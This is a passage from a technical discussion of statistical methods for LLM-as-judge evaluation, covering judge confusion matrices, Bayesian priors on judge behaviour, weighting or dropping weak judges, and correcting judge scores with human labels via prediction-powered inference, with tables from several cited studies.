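Such a judge would produce the same scores if 10% of X's replies deserved a 1, 80% a 2 and 10% a 3, while the shares for Y were 40%, 10% and 50%. The true averages would be 2.0 for X and 2.1 for Y, so Y would be better. Under both explanations, the judge treats the two systems alike and gives better replies higher scores on average. Scoring more replies cannot show which explanation is correct.

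A judge's average score need not rise evenly with quality. In this example, the judge gives an average of 1.2 to replies that deserve a 1, 2.5 to those that deserve a 2, and 2.8 to those that deserve a 3. This favors a system with many mediocre replies, because their scores are inflated the most. A two-level scale avoids this problem because it has no middle score.

The *simplex* in the paper's full title refers to a geometric picture of the same problem. On a three-point scale, the judge's three rows of habits are the corners of a triangle, and each system's observed scores are a point inside it. The point's position relative to the corners gives the true shares, but we can't observe the corners.

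The theorem uses only how often each judge gives each score to each system, not which replies the judges agree on. If three judges make independent errors, one could estimate their confusion matrices from that agreement, as in the Dawid–Skene model. The estimates could be wrong if the judges are LLMs that share errors.

Two-level scoring can also rank systems in the wrong order, because the judge's error rates may differ between systems. A strong system's wrong answers may be harder to spot. Suppose the judge passes 90% of right answers from both system X and system Y, but passes 60% of X's wrong answers, which are plausible, and only 20% of Y's, which are obvious. If X is right 70% of the time and Y 75%, the judge passes 81% of X's answers and 72.5% of Y's, so X ranks higher even though Y is right more often.

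Judges may also show self-preference, rating models from their own family too highly. In Vossler and colleagues' data from MT-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an older Claude model an average of 4.54 and GPT-4 4.44, while GPT-4o mini gave them 4.36 and 4.41. Each judge ranked the model from its own family first, but with about 80 replies per system, differences this small could be due to chance.

### How far rankings move when the prior changes

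If the data can't determine how a judge behaves, estimates of its behavior have to rely on a prior. Vossler and colleagues use one prior for the judge's confusion matrix and another for how far that matrix departs from being constant.

The model builds the confusion matrix one row at a time. It starts with the judge's scores for replies that deserve a 1, moves some of the probability to higher scores to get the row for replies that deserve a 2, and repeats this for a 3. Probability never moves to a lower score, so a better reply can't have a lower expected score. A setting called $\beta_{\max}$ controls how strongly the prior favours moves to the correct score. For a typical judge, on average a third of the probability on score 1 moves to score 2 when $\beta_{\max}$ is 0, and 85% does when it is 20.

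For constancy, they replace a system's true shares $\pi_k$ with a mixture that can differ between judges:

$$\pi_k^{(j)}=(1-W_kR_j)\,\pi_k+W_kR_j\,Z_k$$

$Z_k$ is a random set of shares, which Vossler and colleagues tilt towards high scores in their experiments to represent inflated ratings. $R_j$ belongs to the judge and $W_k$ to the system, and each has an expected value of ω/(1 + ω). At ω = 0, constancy is exact. At ω = 8, each factor has a mean of about 89%, and the formula multiplies the two, so the random part's expected contribution is 79%, still a large departure from constancy. Vossler and colleagues describe this contribution as 90%, which is roughly the mean of each factor alone.

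They tested this on five benchmarks. GPQA and MMLU-Pro contain multiple-choice questions, Omni-MATH contains competition problems, and SummEval and MT-Bench contain replies that people had rated. For the first three, two judges chosen for their modest ability, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, scored up to 19 systems. In the table, stability is the correlation between the rankings at ω = 0 and ω = 8, accuracy is the correlation with the true ranking, and coverage is the share of systems whose true rank lies inside the method's 95% interval. The bootstrap ranks systems by average score and accounts only for chance in which questions were in the test.

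| Benchmark | Score levels | Stability | Accuracy, bootstrap | Accuracy, Bayesian | Coverage, bootstrap | Coverage, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2 | above 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 3 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval | 5 | above 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 73% | 92% |
| MT-Bench | 5 | above 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

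The least stable ranking comes from a two-level benchmark, and the rankings on both five-level benchmarks are stable. In these data, constancy and the distance between systems mattered more than the number of levels. The systems were far apart on MT-Bench and close together on Omni-MATH.

Changing $\beta_{\max}$ hardly changed any ranking, with correlations above 0.99 throughout. Vossler and colleagues conclude that the data outweigh this prior. Their theorem implies that this is only part of the explanation, because with three or more levels no amount of data can rule out every judge that would reverse the order. Some of the stability must come from assumptions the priors share. A prior centred on judges who inflate mediocre replies might have changed the rankings more.

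As with the crowdsourced labels earlier, the Bayesian method changed the stated confidence much more than it changed the estimates. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true rank for about half of the systems. The Bayesian intervals were wider and so contained it far more often, but still less than 95% of the time on Omni-MATH. The reference ranking for Omni-MATH is also less certain, because the same judges produced it after seeing model solutions.

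### Keeping or dropping weak judges

Li argues that a developer who can measure each judge on gold items shouldn't keep only the best. If we know the exact probability of every pattern of votes, adding another judge can't make our probabilities worse on average, because we could always ignore the new votes.

Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors. The two weak judges never change the log-odds verdict, since their combined weight of 0.81 is less than the strong judge's 1.39. But their votes affect how likely the verdict is to be right, which is useful for deciding which replies to send to an expert. The verdict is right 90% of the time when all three agree, but only 64% of the time when both weak judges disagree with the strong one.

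The argument assumes that we know how the votes depend on one another. Li also reports what happens when the formula treats the votes as independent. In the table, 38 judges chose between two answers on JudgeBench and 104 did so on RewardBench. Half of the pairs served as gold items. The Bayesian weights use a Beta(1, 1) prior for each judge. *Log loss* is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability given to the correct answer. A constant prediction of 50% scores 0.69.

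| Method | JudgeBench: correct | JudgeBench: log loss | RewardBench: correct | RewardBench: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.4% | 0.57 | 90.2% | 0.35 |
| Plug-in log-odds weights | 73.9% | 1.23 | 93.6% | 0.42 |
| Bayesian weights, all judges | 73.9% | 1.22 | 93.6% | 0.41 |
| Bayesian weights, best three judges | 80.3% | 0.50 | 95.7% | 0.20 |

The prior makes almost no difference here, as we would expect with so many gold items, but dropping judges helps a lot. On JudgeBench, the full panel's probabilities are worse than predicting 50% every time, probably because the method counts dozens of judges who share errors as independent sources of evidence.

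Li's main claim is that keeping every judge becomes the better choice after *calibration*, which uses the gold items to adjust the panel's final probability. The results behind this claim look unreliable. In one of them, calibration raises the accuracy of a simple majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. An adjustment to one overall score shouldn't be able to find every pair that the panel got wrong. Nearly all the correct answers probably had the same label, so the calibrator learned to give that label every time, but Li doesn't report the balance of labels. Until someone repeats the test with balanced labels, we can't use it to decide whether to keep weak judges or how few gold items are enough.

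One of Li's adjustments avoids this problem. It divides every log-odds by the same number, which can make the panel less confident but can't favour either label. On JudgeBench, it cuts the full panel's log loss from 1.22 to 0.55. The adjustment requires estimating only that one number, but the result is still slightly worse than that of the best three judges without any adjustment. Dropping weak judges therefore looks sensible for a method that assumes independence, and the case for keeping them depends on modelling the judges' shared errors.

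### How far to trust a single verdict

A method can rank systems well and still assign badly wrong confidence to its judgment of a single reply. Li's Bayesian panel assigned at least 90% confidence to its judgments on 87% of JudgeBench pairs, but only 78% of those judgments were right. AGORA's tests don't check for this error, since they measure only the order of the items.

A developer can avoid the independence assumption by treating the whole panel as one rater and keeping a separate record for each margin. Suppose five judges grade 100 gold replies, with a Beta(2, 1) prior on the majority's reliability at each margin:

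| Vote | Gold replies | Majority right | Estimated reliability | Log-odds rule with *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 60 | 54 | 89% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 25 | 18 | 71% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 15 | 8 | 56% | 70% |

The estimates include any errors that the judges share, because the gold items show how often a unanimous panel is wrong. But the table doesn't record which judges voted which way. Five judges can produce 32 patterns of votes, too many to estimate separately from 100 replies, so the developer has to choose between this coarse table and a model of the judges. If the panel is lenient, passes and fails also need separate tables.

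The prior matters most for margins with few gold replies, just as it did for raters with short records.

### Correcting scores with human labels

Gold items can also correct a system's average score. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's average over many unlabelled replies and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones. If $f_i$ is the judge's score and $y_i$ the human's, the estimate is

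$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}f_i\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}(y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a system's 2,000 unlabelled replies. People then grade another 100 replies, chosen at random. They fail 12 that the judge passed and pass 4 that the judge failed, so their pass rate is 8 points lower than the judge's. Subtracting 8 points gives an estimate of 72%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 80%. The judge's scores alone would give a narrower interval, from 78% to 82%, but it would probably miss the true pass rate.

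How much the judge adds depends on how often it disagrees with people. Here, the estimate is as precise as one from about 125 human labels without a judge, so the 2,000 automatic scores add as much precision as 25 extra human labels. If the judge had wrongly passed only 3 of the 100 and wrongly failed 1, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 360 human labels. A judge that good may not exist for the strongest new systems. Li cites a 2025 paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, who claim in its title that, at the frontier, an LLM judge "won't beat twice the data".

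A small gold set can improve the confidence intervals for a ranking but make the ranking itself less accurate. Vossler and colleagues tried prediction-powered inference with correct scores for 5% of the questions. Its intervals covered 89% of the true ranks on GPQA, 95% on MMLU-Pro and 90% on Omni-MATH, much better than the bootstrap. But its ranking on GPQA had a correlation of only 0.77 with the true ranking, compared with 0.92 for the uncorrected average. Each system's correction has its own sampling error. In the example above, using 20 labels instead of 100 would give the correction a standard error of nine points, more than the gap between many neighbouring systems.

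The alternative is to assume that *t* and *f* are the same for every system and estimate them from all the systems' labels together. The corrected pass rate is the observed rate minus *f*, divided by *t* − *f*, so the 68% in the earlier example becomes 70%. This correction is much less noisy, but it cannot change a two-level ranking because it rescales every system's score in the same way. Human labels can improve such a ranking only by showing that the judge's *t* or *f* differs between systems.

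A developer can use a prior to compromise between correcting each system separately and applying one correction to all. Each system has its own *t* and *f*, but the prior partially pools them, so a system with few labels gets roughly the common correction and a system with many gets its own. Vossler and colleagues note that their Bayesian model could include gold labels in this way, but they haven't tested it.

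Labels may be better used to choose the panel than to correct its ratings. Ahn used a quarter of each data set to pick the five judges that agreed most with people, which took only 90 labelled replies for Topical-Chat. On the remaining items, AGORA with these five judges beat the best single judge by 0.015 to 0.046. This gain was larger than the one AGORA's weights gave over the plain mean on random panels.

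### Reporting a ranking that depends on the prior

The two explanations of X's and Y's scores fit the data equally well, so the scores can't change their relative probability. If these are the only two possibilities, a developer who initially thought the judge was four times as likely to be perfect as to inflate mediocre replies should report an 80% chance that X is better, whether the test has a hundred replies or a million. An error bar that shrinks to nothing as the test grows is therefore misleading unless gold items have ruled out the second explanation.

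When there are many systems to compare, Vossler and colleagues recommend starting from exact constancy and a moderately good judge, then varying one prior at a time. The report should give each system's range of ranks under the priors tried, and say which pairs change places and at what setting. If it says "X stays ahead of Y unless the judge inflates one system's scores by more than ten points", readers who know the judge can decide whether inflation that large is plausible. An overall correlation between rankings can hide a change in the pair that matters, since swapping the top two of 19 systems leaves the correlation at 0.998.

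Human labels also help most with the pairs of systems that change places in the ranking. If the judge disagrees with people as often as in the 100-reply example, and its errors on the two systems are unrelated, 100 labels per system are enough to establish a difference of about 11 points. Establishing a five-point difference takes about 480 labels per system. If the labels would cost more than the answer is worth, the two systems can share a rank.
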